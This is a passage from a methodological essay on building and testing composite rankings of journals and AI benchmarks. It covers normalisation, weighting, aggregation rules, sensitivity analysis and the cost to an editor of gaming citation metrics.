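| A | 0.71 | 0.69 | 1.67 | 1.08 |
| B | 0.56 | 0.63 | 2.00 | 0.67 |
| C | 0.64 | 0.67 | 2.33 | 0.38 |
| D | −0.92 | 0.11 | 4.33 | −0.96 |
| E | −0.99 | 0.08 | 4.67 | −1.17 |

C overtakes B on z-scores and min-max scores purely because of its size. It stays behind B on ranks, because first place on the h-index counts the same whether C's figure is 61 or 150. An outlier's z-score cannot exceed √(n − 1) when the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n. That limit is 2 for five journals but almost 10 for 100, so outliers can distort the scores more on a long list.

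The last column of the table uses winsorising, which replaces an outlier with the next highest value. The pocket guide suggests considering it when an indicator's skewness is above 2 and its kurtosis above 3.5, or when the kurtosis alone is above 10. These thresholds suit longer lists than this one, where the skewness of the five h-indexes is only 1.2 even with C at 150. Taking logarithms is gentler and shrinks C's lead on the h-index without removing it. With logged h-indexes, B is ahead again, with a mean z-score of 0.63 to C's 0.57.

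Whether to shrink an outlier depends on its cause. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Step 3* (2018), outliers often indicate either a measurement error or a population with a heavy tail. The builder of the composite should correct an error at its source. In citation data, extreme values are mostly real, and a builder who winsorises them decides that being far ahead should count for no more than being narrowly ahead.

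Ranks discard the size of the gaps between journals. In Valderrama and colleagues' data, the top three impact factors are 8.210, 5.366 and 5.361. The gap between first and second is more than 500 times the gap between second and third, but each counts as one place. In the crowded middle of a list, a trivial difference in citations can move a journal several places.

Still, nobody knows how much better a journal is for having twice the impact factor, so the information lost by ranking may not matter much, and ranks are a reasonable default when the metrics are heavily skewed. Z-scores of logged values are a good alternative if large leads should count more than small ones.

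### How the other journals on the list affect a score

All these methods score a journal relative to the others on the list, so adding or removing journals can change the order of the rest. For example, with C's h-index back at 50, adding two weak journals, F and G, moves E ahead of D on mean rank, although nothing about D or E has changed. F and G have impact factors of 1.5 and 1, SNIPs of 0.95 and 0.85, and h-indexes of 15 and 10. Both fall between D and E on SNIP and below both on the other metrics, so D drops from 5th to 7th on SNIP and its mean rank becomes 5.00, behind E's 4.67. With z-scores, D stays ahead of E, but its lead falls from 0.24 to 0.14.

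Aleskerov, Pislyakov and Subochev (2014), in *Ranking Journals in Economics, Management and Political Science by Social Choice Theory*, object to adding up metric values at all. A sum is meaningful only if the values can sensibly be added, and the weights need a justification, which they say they do not have for these metrics. Instead, they compare journals in pairs, and one journal beats another if it is ahead on a majority of the metrics. D beats E on two of the three metrics, and F and G do not affect this result. B also beats C by two to one, even when C's h-index is 150.

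Majority comparisons can form a cycle, however. Suppose one metric ranks three journals X, Y, Z, a second ranks them Y, Z, X, and a third ranks them Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one. Turning such results into a ranking requires a further rule. One rule that Aleskerov and colleagues use is the Copeland rule, which in its usual form subtracts each journal's defeats from its victories. That count depends on which other journals are on the list, so pairwise comparison reduces this dependence but does not remove it.

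### Four published composites

In *Relative measure index*, Raj and Zainab (2012) proposed averaging a journal's z-scores on several criteria, the method used above for journals A to E. They demonstrated it on 2008 data from Thomson Reuters (now Clarivate). They criticized existing metrics for treating every citation as equally important, and mistakenly included SJR, which gives more weight to citations from prestigious journals. Z-scores wouldn't solve that problem, because they rescale a finished metric without changing how it counts citations. They can correct for differences between fields if the analyst calculates them separately for each field.

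Hsu, Tsai and Li (2015), in *A hybrid indicator for journal ranking*, describe the Standardized Average (SA) index as a method based on the Borda count, although its name suggests a method like Raj and Zainab's. They used it to combine the impact factor and h-index of 85 journals in health care sciences and services, with citations from 2009 to 2013. The two indexes treat outliers differently, which matters when comparing them.

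Abdul Hameed and colleagues extended the SA index in *Toward the consolidation of a multi-metric-based journal ranking and categorization system*. Their version uses CiteScore, SNIP, SJR, the h-index, Eigenfactor and the impact factor, and they tested it on journals in artificial intelligence and in computer vision. They count three databases as sources, but one is SCImago, which calculates SJR from Scopus data. At least three of the six metrics therefore share any errors in the Scopus data. Eigenfactor and the h-index also tend to rise when a journal publishes more papers.

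Bradshaw and Brook handled both problems more carefully. To reduce redundancy, they left out the five-year impact factor, a second Google metric and a third Elsevier one, each of which closely tracked a metric they kept. They dropped the cited half-life because the database gave no exact values above 10. They also found that h5 rose with the number of articles a journal published, with rank correlations between 0.52 and 0.75, so they divided h5 by the base-10 logarithm of that number. This divides h5 by 3 for a journal with 1,000 articles and by 2 for one with 100, so the larger journal needs an h5 50% higher to get the same adjusted value.

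They applied the method to 100 journals in ecology, 100 in medicine, 50 multidisciplinary journals and three sets of 25. Unlike the other three composites, theirs includes an interval around each journal's mean rank, which they calculate by a procedure called κ-resampling.

1. Rank the journals on each metric and average each journal's five ranks.
2. Draw a random selection of journals from the list with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all, and recalculate the mean ranks.
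3. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
4. Discard results more than κ standard deviations from the average, with κ set at 2. Recalculate the average and standard deviation, and repeat this clipping five times.
5. Use the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a journal's results as the ends of its interval.

The clipping comes from image processing, where it removes artefacts when several exposures are combined. It probably makes the intervals narrower than the middle 95 per cent of the unclipped results.

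This kind of interval measures how much a journal's position depends on which other journals are on the list, as when F and G affected D and E. Bradshaw and Brook say it is not a confidence interval. It doesn't account for chance variation in citations from year to year, or for a metric that measures quality badly. It is still useful. The intervals for the top seven or so medical journals overlapped, so the order among them doesn't mean much.

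### Evidence that the composites work

Hsu and colleagues report that the SA index correlates above 0.9 with both the impact factor and the h-index. Some correlation of this kind is built into any average, and the arithmetic shows how much. If k standardised indicators all correlate with each other at r, their average correlates with each of them at

√([1 + (k − 1)r] / k)

Two unrelated indicators would each correlate with their average at 0.71. If they correlated with each other above 0.62, each would correlate with the average above 0.9. The SA index result therefore shows that the two metrics overlap among health care journals, which anyone could have found without building an index. That overlap might not hold in other fields. Tsai (2014), in *Citation impact analysis of top ranked computer science journals and their rankings*, found a very low correlation between the impact factor and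 h-index among leading computer science journals. If that correlation were 0.1, each metric would correlate with the average at 0.74, but this would not make the index a better or worse measure of quality.

Hameed and colleagues report that their six-metric index significantly outperforms the SA index. This result was certain in advance if performance was measured by average correlation with the six metrics. No weighted sum of standardised indicators has a higher average correlation with them than their plain average, and an index that uses two of the six is a weighted sum with zero weight on the other four. Hameed and colleagues also compare their ranking with those of Scopus, SJR and a Pakistani recognition system. SJR is one of the six metrics, and Scopus supplies the data for several of them, so agreement with either is also weak evidence for the index.

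Aleskerov and colleagues studied rankings of 212 economics, 93 management and 99 political science journals, and found that their combined rankings represented the set of seven single-metric rankings better than any one of the seven did. This is a good reason to use a composite to summarize the metrics, but it leaves open whether the metrics measure quality.

Bradshaw and Brook's principal component analysis has a similar limit. For 25 journals in ecology and general science, the first component explained 95.3 per cent of the variance in the five metrics and the second only 2.1 per cent. These figures don't establish that any one metric would have ranked the journals much as the composite did, because two extreme journals can produce a first component this large almost by themselves. The 25 included *Nature* and *Science*, which the clustering analysis separated from all the others. If five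 metrics were uncorrelated among 23 journals, and two more journals were ten standard deviations higher on all five, the first component would still explain about 90 per cent. Using ranks would prevent this, but according to the paper's methods section the analysis used standardised metrics, although a caption mentions ranks.

The survey of 188 ecologists, who classified the same 25 journals, is better evidence because it comes from outside the composite. The respondents worked in 29 countries, but 69 per cent were in Australia, the United States and the United Kingdom. Bradshaw and Brook compared the ecologists' order with the composite 1,000 times, each time picking a random value from each journal's interval, so they reported the correlation as a range, 0.68 to 0.84. The median was 0.77, and for the 58 respondents with the most publications it was 0.76.

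The ecologists thought more highly of *Ecology*, *Conservation Biology* and *The American Naturalist* than the metrics did, and less highly of *Current Biology* and *BioScience*. This suggests that the ecologists weren't just recalling impact factors, although Bradshaw and Brook accept that some circularity is inevitable. The wide range of journals also raises the correlation. Almost any sensible method would put *Nature* above a specialist ecology journal, and agreement would probably be lower among 25 journals of similar standing.

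The survey doesn't show that combining five metrics was worthwhile, because Bradshaw and Brook don't report how well the impact factor alone matched the ecologists' opinions. They say their result compares favourably with an earlier survey of physicians, in which the impact factor had an R² of 0.62 with practitioners' ratings and 0.83 with researchers' ratings. R² is the square of a correlation, so the correlations were about 0.79 and 0.91, both higher than the composite's 0.77. A direct comparison is unreliable because the two surveys covered different fields and journals, but it doesn't support the idea that a composite predicts reputation better than a single metric.

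A builder can also include expert opinion in the composite itself. *A Borda count approach to combine subjective and objective based MIS journal rankings* (Tsai, Hu and Ke, 2014) does this for journals in management information systems. Using ranks makes this easy because survey results and citation counts then need no common unit. Including expert opinion may well improve the score, but the builder then needs a different survey to test it.

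None of this evidence concerns gaming. Bradshaw and Brook mention gaming of the impact factor in their introduction but did not simulate manipulation of their composite. The abstracts of the papers by Raj and Zainab, Hsu and colleagues, and Hameed and colleagues don't describe such a simulation either. A basic one would have taken little work. The analyst would add the citations that a self-citing editor could arrange, recalculate every metric they affect, and record how far the journal climbs. How far it climbs depends partly on the weight of each metric and on how the composite combines them.

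## Choosing weights and a combining rule, and testing the ranking

The averages in the previous section gave every indicator the same weight. More generally, a weighted composite is

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

where x₁ to xₖ are a journal's standardised indicators and the weights add up to 1. People argue about weights more than about most other parts of a composite, because weights look like a declaration of what matters. But when indicators overlap as much as citation metrics do, most reasonable sets of weights produce nearly the same ranking.

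### Ways of setting weights

The obvious method is to ask experts. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes budget allocation, in which each expert divides, say, 100 tokens among the indicators. If the indicators are formative, such judgement is hard to avoid, because the weights help define the construct. For reflective indicators, the best weights depend on how accurate each indicator is, which experts seldom know. *Where Do Your Citations Come From?* (Alam, 2026) presents a tool that scores researchers partly by giving less credit for citations from colleagues and co-authors, and acknowledges that the weights are experimental defaults that still need calibration.

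Experts tend to be better at choosing indicators than at combining them. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes a study in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated overall severity. The overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' coded features did. One way round this is to have experts judge whole cases, fit a linear model to their judgements, and use the model's weights to score later cases. Such models usually predict outcomes better than the experts whose judgements they were fitted to, probably because they leave out the experts' inconsistency.

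Dawes knew of one published exception, in which 43 loan officers judged which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. Most of the officers did better than the models of their own judgements. But several of the financial ratios were highly skewed. When another researcher normalised the ratios before fitting the models, the result reversed, and 72 per cent of the models beat the officers.

Principal-component weights require neither experts nor an outside measure. The builder takes the weights from the first component, which gives more weight to indicators that correlate strongly with the others. Suppose four near-duplicates correlate with each other at 0.9, and a fifth indicator correlates with each of them at 0.3. The fifth indicator then gets less than 10 per cent of the total weight, against 20 per cent in a plain average. If the near-duplicates share an error, that error affects the score more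 than it would in a plain average. Paruolo and colleagues also find such weights difficult to interpret and communicate, and report that the builders of the Product Market Regulation Index gave them up for something simpler.

If the builder has an outside measure of the construct, they can use regression to find the weights that best predict that measure. According to Dawes, regression needs 15 or 20 cases per indicator before its weights do better than equal weights on new data. The survey of ecologists that Bradshaw and Brook used covered 25 journals, which is only five for each of their five metrics. The UK's research assessment covers far more articles, but weights fitted to its grades would also reproduce any favouritism towards famous journals.

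Data envelopment analysis chooses a separate set of non-negative weights for each journal. These weights make that journal's score as high as possible, provided that no journal on the list would score above 1 with the same weights. Here are the results for the five invented journals from the previous section, with C's h-index at its original 50.

| Journal | Impact factor | SNIP | h-index | Score with its own best weights |
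|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1.4 | 60 | 1.00 |
| B | 5 | 1.6 | 40 | 1.00 |
| C | 4 | 1.2 | 50 | 0.85 |
| D | 3 | 0.8 | 30 | 0.55 |
| E | 2 | 1.0 | 20 | 0.63 |

A and B tie because each has the highest value on some metric. E overtakes D because all of E's weight goes on SNIP, the only metric on which it beats D. The weights can't be called unfair to any journal, which is useful when a ranking covers countries or departments with different priorities. But this method is an odd way to estimate one underlying quality, because it discards each journal's least flattering evidence. Builders can limit the problem by setting a minimum weight for each indicator.

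### The case for equal weights

In Dawes's main example, psychology faculty at the University of Oregon rated 111 graduate students, and he tried to predict the ratings from test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's first university. Regression weights estimated on half the students produced predictions that correlated at 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. An equally weighted sum of the three standardised predictors correlated at 0.48. The admissions committee's ratings correlated at only 0.19, although that figure is based on 23 students.

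A gap of 0.10 in a sample this small could be partly luck, but there is a general reason to expect equal weights to do well. *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models* (Wainer, 1976) proved that, under very general circumstances, replacing regression coefficients with equal weights loses almost no accuracy on the original sample. Equal weights are also more robust than least-squares weights, because they are not estimated from the sample and so cannot fit its chance features.

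A short calculation shows how little the weights can matter. If k standardised indicators all correlate with each other at r, the correlation between a weighted average and the plain average is

√([r + (1 − r)/k] / [r + (1 − r)Σw²])

where Σw² is the sum of the squared weights. Take five indicators with weights of 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 per cent, which is about as unequal as most committees would dare to be. When r is 0.8, the weighted and plain averages correlate at 0.99. The correlation is 0.97 when r is 0.5, and still 0.84 when the indicators are unrelated.

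Dawes stresses that somebody must first choose good predictors and know the direction of each, so that a higher value means more of the construct whatever the other predictors show. For the argument to hold, the indicators also need comparable scales and roughly similar accuracy. When two independent indicators have error variances of 1 and 4, as in an earlier example, weights of 0.8 and 0.2 reduce the error variance of their average from 1.25 under equal weights to 0.80, so the weaker indicator becomes useful once its weight is small enough. But the builder has to know the error variances at least roughly to choose such weights, and nobody knows them for journals.

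For citation metrics, equal weights for each group of near-duplicates, and for the metrics within each group, are therefore a sensible default. Equal weights are harder to defend for formative composites, such as an index of a country's development. If the indicators are only weakly related, different weights can produce quite different rankings, so choosing equal weights is as much a value judgement as choosing any others.

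### Stated weights and actual influence

An indicator with a weight of 20 per cent can account for more or less than 20 per cent of the differences between scores. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administrative work, and averages the three ratings because she considers them equally important.

First, suppose the three indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have variances of 1. The squared correlation with the average is then 0.778 for publications and 0.016 for each of the others. By this measure, publications have 49 times the influence, purely because their values are more spread out.

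Standardising equalises the variances. But if teaching and administration correlate at 0.7, and neither correlates with publications, the squared correlations with the composite score are 0.227 for publications and 0.657 for each of the other two. A researcher could fairly complain that research counts for about a third as much as teaching. To equalise the three, the dean would have to give publications 46 per cent of the weight and the other two 27 per cent each. This is close to giving publications half the weight and splitting the other half between teaching and administration.

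For real composites, Paruolo and colleagues use a more general measure, the correlation ratio, which also works when the relationship between an indicator and the score is curved:

S = variance of the expected score given the indicator / variance of the score

An indicator's S is the proportion by which the variance of the score would fall, on average, if we could hold that indicator fixed. When the relationship between the indicator and the score is linear, S is their squared correlation. Because the indicators are correlated with one another, their values of S can add up to more than 1. The table gives the estimates for the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, with the last column rescaled to add up to 100 per cent.

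| Indicator | Stated weight | S | Share of total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of academics | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| Opinion of recruiters | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| Citations per academic | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

The two opinion surveys have half the stated weight but 61 per cent of the influence. The number of staff per student, the ranking's main evidence about teaching, has less than half the influence its weight suggests. The 2009 Human Development Index scores countries on life expectancy, literacy, school enrolment and income. Its weights ranged from 11 to 33 per cent, but S, the share of the variance in the scores that fixing an indicator would remove, ranged only from 0.78 to 0.84. The four indicators are so strongly correlated that Paruolo and colleagues call the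 weights "little more than cosmetic". In the Sustainable Society Index, two groups of indicators each had a weight of two-sevenths, but fixing one would remove roughly two-thirds of the variance and fixing the other less than a tenth, because some of the groups are negatively correlated.

Builders cannot always fix such mismatches by changing the weights. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would make each indicator's influence, measured by squared correlation, match its declared importance. Of the five composites they tried, only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution without negative weights. In a university ranking, a negative weight would penalise universities for something the ranking is meant to reward.

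Their comparison is somewhat unfair to the builders, because S depends on the square of the weight. Two uncorrelated standardised indicators with weights of 40 and 20 per cent have S values in a ratio of four to one, yet few people would say the builders had misstated the weights. S also includes influence that an indicator has only through its correlation with others. If one country raised its school enrolment and changed nothing else, its 2009 development score would rise in proportion to the stated weight of 11 per cent, however high S was. Stated weights are therefore the right measure of what a unit gains by improving one indicator, while S is a better measure of what separates high scorers from low scorers in the existing data.

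### The US hospital star ratings

In 2016 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that runs Medicare, began giving hospitals overall ratings of one to five stars. It sorted dozens of measures into groups such as mortality, safety and readmissions. Within each group, it fitted a latent-variable model, which treats the measures as reflective indicators of one unobserved quality and estimates from the data how strongly each depends on it. The agency then combined the group scores using weights it had chosen itself.

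Like the first principal component, such a model gives the most influence to measures that correlate with one another. In the safety group, a single measure that summarised several kinds of complication came to dominate. When the agency prepared an update in 2018, much of that influence had shifted to complications after hip and knee replacements. Some hospitals faced large rating changes that were largely unrelated to any change in their care. The agency postponed the update.

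Since 2021 it has used a simple average of the standardised measures within each group, because it wanted a simpler method that let hospitals predict how much each measure would count from year to year. The average does not identify the most accurate measures, but neither did the earlier model, which estimated how closely the measures agreed with each other. Hospital safety is so varied that there was little reason to expect the measures to reflect one underlying quality.

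### Combining rules and compensation

A weighted average allows full compensation, which means a high value on one indicator can make up for a low value on another at a fixed rate. Other rules allow less compensation or treat extreme values differently. Suppose a composite has five indicators, each scored from 0 to 100. A steady journal scores 60 on all of them, and an uneven one scores 95, 90, 75, 70 and 10.

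| Rule | Steady journal | Uneven journal | Uneven journal if the 10 falls to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 60 | 68.0 | 67.0 |
| Geometric mean | 60 | 53.8 | 46.8 |
| Trimmed mean, without the highest and lowest | 60 | 78.3 | 78.3 |
| Median | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| Minimum | 60 | 10 | 5 |

The geometric mean multiplies the five values and takes the fifth root. Compensation is proportional, so halving one value cancels out doubling another, and a fall from 10 to 5 on one indicator lowers a journal's score far more than a fall from 95 to 90. The rule needs positive numbers, which excludes z-scores, and a single zero reduces the whole score to zero. Builders who use min-max scaling therefore need to avoid giving the lowest unit exactly 0. Averaging logarithms and converting back also gives the geometric mean, so a builder who takes logs of citation metrics to reduce their skew also reduces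 compensation, perhaps unintentionally.

The United Nations Development Programme switched the Human Development Index from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, so that a country could not fully make up for poor health with high income. Paruolo and colleagues recalculated that year's index with an arithmetic mean and found that health, education and income had about the same relative influence with either mean. The change could still make a large difference for a country that scores very low on one of the three.

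If the composite score is the minimum of the indicators, high values on the others cannot compensate for the lowest. This is appropriate when every indicator represents a requirement, as in a safety inspection. It is a poor way to combine noisy measurements of one quality, because the lowest reading is often the one that error has pushed down the most. If five readings have independent, normally distributed errors, the lowest is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the true value, and the gap grows as indicators are added.

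The median and the trimmed mean leave out the uneven journal's 10 altogether. They don't limit compensation, because the journal doesn't need a high value elsewhere to make up for its low one. They make sense when an extreme value is probably a mistake, but they are dangerous when it is the most important fact about the unit. They are also somewhat less accurate than the mean when nothing has gone wrong. If five errors are independent and normal, each with variance s², the error variance is 0.20s² for the mean, 0.23s² for the trimmed mean and 0.29s² for the median. Whether the protection is worth this loss of accuracy depends on how likely somebody is to tamper with one or two indicators.

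The distinction between reflective and formative indicators helps in deciding whether to average them. Averaging is useful for reflective indicators because it lets a reading that is too high compensate for one that is too low. If the indicators are formative, meaning they are separate parts of the construct, the builder has to decide whether strength in one part makes up for weakness in another.

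### Rankings built from other rankings

In some fields, universities, professional bodies and national agencies have already produced dozens of ranked lists of journals. A builder can treat each list as an indicator and average the ranks, or train a model on journals that experts have rated and use it to predict ratings for the rest. Two examples from 2015 are *Data-driven journal meta-ranking in business and management* (Ennas, Biggio and Di Guardo) and *Towards a consolidation of worldwide journal rankings* (Tüselmann, Sinkovics and Pishchulov). The second classifies journals with random forests and calculates an aggregate rating with data envelopment analysis.

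A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts journals by a series of questions, such as whether the impact factor is above 3 and whether a particular national list gives the journal its top grade. Each tree is trained on a different random sample of the journals and considers a random selection of the indicators at each step. The forest's prediction is the majority vote of its trees. Random forests suit journal lists because they can pick up irregular relationships, such as a list that is generous to one subfield, and can fill in grades for journals that some lists omit.

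A trained model learns the biases in its training list. If the experts overrated old and famous journals, the forest will overrate journals that resemble them, and its high rate of agreement with the experts' list will look like success. The lists are also not fully independent, because compilers read each other's lists and consult the impact factor. Averaging twenty lists may therefore be little better than averaging two or three independent ones.

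### Testing a ranking

Every choice described so far is open to dispute, so a builder should find out which of them the ranking depends on. The simplest test is to leave out each indicator in turn and recompute the ranking. For example, with z-scores, equal weights and C's h-index raised to 150, C ranks second among journals A to E. It drops to third without the h-index, and rises to first if the builder leaves out only the impact factor or only SNIP. C's position depends almost entirely on one extreme figure, which readers couldn't tell from a published ranking that showed only "2nd".

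Resampling tests how much chance affects the result. Bradshaw and Brook's κ-resampling redraws the list of journals. An analyst who wanted to measure chance variation in the citations would redraw each journal's papers instead. If one paper could raise a small journal's impact factor from 0.2 to 2.0, the resulting interval would be very wide.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ran a test of this second kind on AI language models. It ranked small sets of models on accuracy, speed and length of answer, using exam questions from 57 subjects, and then redrew the questions at random with replacement. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1 per cent of the redrawn samples, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6 per cent. The top place is commonly more secure than the full order, and a builder who publishes a long list makes a much stronger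 claim than one who names a winner.

Varying one choice at a time can miss combinations that matter. The table shows the order of the top three journals under three scalings and four sets of weights, with C's h-index still at 150. "Doubled" means one metric has half the total weight and the other two a quarter each.

| | Equal weights | Impact factor doubled | SNIP doubled | h-index doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
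| Z-scores | A, C, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Min-max | A, C, B | A, B, C | B, A, C | C, A, B |
| Ranks | A, B, C | A, B, C | A and B tie, C | A, C, B |

If the builder starts with ranks and equal weights, A stays first when only the scaling changes or only the weight of the h-index is doubled, but making both changes puts C first. Across all twelve versions, A always ranks first or second, B and C each range from first to third, and D and E are always the bottom two. The builder could reasonably report that A is probably the best of the five and that B and C are impossible to separate.

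The correlation ratio S can also show which of the builder's choices matters most, if a journal's position replaces the score and the choice replaces the indicator. The choice of weights accounts for 81 per cent of the variance in C's position over the twelve versions, the choice of scaling for just under 10 per cent, and their interaction for the rest. It is therefore not worth arguing about z-scores and min-max here, but it is worth thinking about whether an enormous h-index should count.

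The OECD and the Joint Research Centre include this kind of analysis among the steps in their *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). A full version runs thousands of random combinations and also varies how the builder fills in missing data, which indicators to include and how to aggregate them. Saisana and co-authors developed the approach in 2005 and applied it to university rankings in 2011. Paruolo and colleagues recall that the 2011 analysis could not establish whether the Shanghai or the *Times Higher Education* ranking was better. This limit is typical of such tests. If every indicator shares an error, every version of the ranking contains it, and the results may be stable even though they are wrong.

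### Diversity and stability

AI researchers face the same problem when they combine many tests of a model into one leaderboard. In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) treat the tasks in a benchmark as voters and the models as candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages each model's scores across tasks, and ordinal if it uses only the models' rankings on each task.

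The analysis of ordinal benchmarks starts from a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. With three or more candidates, no method of combining individual rankings into a collective one can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. One condition is that if every voter prefers X to Y, the collective ranking must place X above Y. Another is that no single voter can always decide the outcome. In benchmarks, where tasks act as voters and models as candidates, the condition that usually fails is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires the order of two models to depend only on how those two rank against each other on each task.

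Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and the win rate, which counts how often a model beats another on a task. Four tasks rank three models in the order 1, 2, 3. Three tasks rank them 2, 3, 1, and two rank them 3, 1, 2. Models 1 and 2 tie with 10 wins each. They then add a fourth model, which loses to model 2 on every task but beats model 1 on three. Model 2 now has 19 wins and model 1 has 16 (the paper prints 17, but its rankings give 16), although every task still ranks the original three models in the same order. The win rate produces the same order as the Borda count, so this is the effect that moved journals D and E in the previous section.

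To see how much this matters in practice, Zhang and Hardt measured two properties in seven cardinal and eleven ordinal benchmarks. Diversity is the amount of disagreement between tasks. With n tasks and m models, one adds up each model's ranks and takes Σ, the sum of the squared differences between these totals and their mean. Then

diversity = 1 − 12Σ / [n²(m³ − m)]

which is 0 if all tasks rank the models identically and close to 1 if the rankings are unrelated. Sensitivity is the largest change in the final ranking that they could produce with alterations they regard as irrelevant. In ordinal benchmarks, they took the top fifth of the models and added others from the remaining four-fifths. In cardinal benchmarks, they replaced some of a task's correct answers with random ones, which shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order.

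The more diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. When sensitivity was the proportion of pairs of models that swapped places, its correlation with diversity was 0.96 for cardinal benchmarks and 0.61 for ordinal ones. When sensitivity was the largest move by any one model, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.50. GLUE, a set of nine fairly similar language tasks, had a diversity of 0.16, and 11 per cent of pairs could swap. The Open LLM leaderboard, which mixed common sense, mathematics and science questions, had a diversity of 0.82, and 54 per cent of pairs could swap, more than in a random shuffle.

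These are worst cases, found by an algorithm that searched for the most disruptive alterations. In the main cardinal experiment, an alteration could keep as few as 1 per cent of a task's correct answers. When it had to keep at least half, the proportion of pairs that swapped on the Open LLM leaderboard fell from 54 to 13 per cent. Some of the ordinal figures also sound worse than they are. More than half of the eleven ordinal benchmarks had a largest move of at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but seven of the eleven covered only 26 models. The top fifth was then about five models, so a move of 0.5 was two places.

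It is also debatable whether the alterations to cardinal benchmarks are irrelevant. Replacing 60 per cent of a task's answers with random ones has the same effect on the ranking, apart from chance, as multiplying the task's weight by 0.4. The experiment therefore measures how much the ranking depends on the weights, and the result agrees with the calculation for equal weights. The weights matter unless the indicators correlate highly, in which case almost any weights produce the same order. Some trade-off between diverse indicators and a stable ranking is unavoidable. Using ten copies of the same test would make the ranking stable without improving it.

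Zhang and Hardt's measure of diversity also doesn't distinguish tasks that measure different abilities from tasks that are mostly noise, and the most diverse benchmark in their study consisted of random numbers. Their research group, Social Foundations of Computation, has released *BenchBench* (2024), a software package that calculates both measures, so a builder can at least see where a new benchmark falls on each.

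Later work examines what a builder can do about the trade-off. *Metritocracy* (2025) studies how to choose a small subset of metrics that still represents the full set, including groups of metrics that agree in ranking a particular model highly. Gordienko and colleagues dispute how much Arrow's theorem implies for benchmarks, because the theorem concerns methods that must handle every possible set of rankings, while real metrics follow patterns. If those patterns are regular enough, the pairwise majority voting that Aleskerov and colleagues used for journals satisfies Arrow's other conditions and produces a ranking without cycles.

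They examine three such patterns. A set of rankings is single-peaked if the models can be arranged along a line, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it on either side. It is group-separable if any selection of three or more models contains a group that every metric ranks entirely above or entirely below the rest. The strictest pattern requires that any two metrics order at most one pair of models differently. The first two patterns guarantee a ranking without cycles when the number of metrics is odd, and the third does so for three or more metrics.

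Gordienko and colleagues looked for these patterns in HELM, a suite that records several metrics for each language model. They tested 83 sets of models, most of them with between three and five members, on the 57 exam subjects. Across all their combinations of models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65 per cent of cases, against 66.64 per cent for random rankings. But the proportion depended heavily on the metrics:

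| Three metrics used | Single-peaked | Consistent majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 82.39% | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 39.79% | 80.84% |

The accuracy metrics all check whether the model's answer matches the correct one and differ mainly in how strictly they treat extra text, so we should expect them to agree. Combining metrics causes problems more often when they measure different things. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers. Majority voting across these three metrics therefore ranks GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4. A search over all the models found such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. Averaging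 each model's ranks avoids cycles, but adding one model reversed the order of two others in 44 subjects.

These results soften Zhang and Hardt's conclusion but don't overturn it. Zhang and Hardt treat tasks as voters, while Gordienko and colleagues use metrics on a single task. In both setups, similar indicators are easy to combine into a ranking, and dissimilar ones often are not. A builder can check which case applies before publishing. Gordienko and colleagues suggest testing whether majority voting gives a consistent ranking and, if it doesn't, looking for one model that beats all the others. If there is none, the builder can publish a shortlist, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, 40 of 80 datasets gave a consistent ranking and another 21 had a clear winner. All but one of the remaining 19 could be reduced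 to a shortlist.

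## Calculating what it takes to game a composite

Anyone who games a composite has to choose which indicators to move, how far to move them, and how much expense and risk of getting caught to accept. The composite's builder can do the same calculation before publishing the score, using rough estimates of the expense and risk.

### The cheapest way to overtake a rival

Suppose the score is a weighted average of z-scores, and an editor wants to overtake a rival journal that is ahead by G. Raising indicator i by dᵢ standard deviations adds wᵢdᵢ to the score, where wᵢ is the indicator's weight. The editor needs the cheapest set of changes for which

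w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₖdₖ ≥ G

If each standard deviation of improvement on indicator i costs pᵢ, the cheapest way to raise the composite by G is to spend everything on the indicator with the lowest pᵢ/wᵢ, and the total cost is G times that ratio. In practice the price usually rises as the editor buys more, since the first few authors readily agree to add a citation and later ones start to complain. The editor then does better to spread the spending until another pound would raise the composite by the same amount on any indicator.

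Suppose three metrics cost £1,000, £3,000 and £6,000 per standard deviation. With equal weights, the lowest ratio of price to weight is £3,000, so an editor can gain half a point for £1,500. If the builder sets the weights in proportion to the prices, at 10, 30 and 60 per cent, the ratio is £10,000 for all three metrics and half a point costs £5,000. No other weights make the cheapest plan more expensive. If the metrics correlate at 0.8, the reweighted score still correlates at 0.99 with the plain average. Reweighting can therefore more than triple the price of gaming the score while hardly changing the ranking, provided the builder has the prices roughly right.

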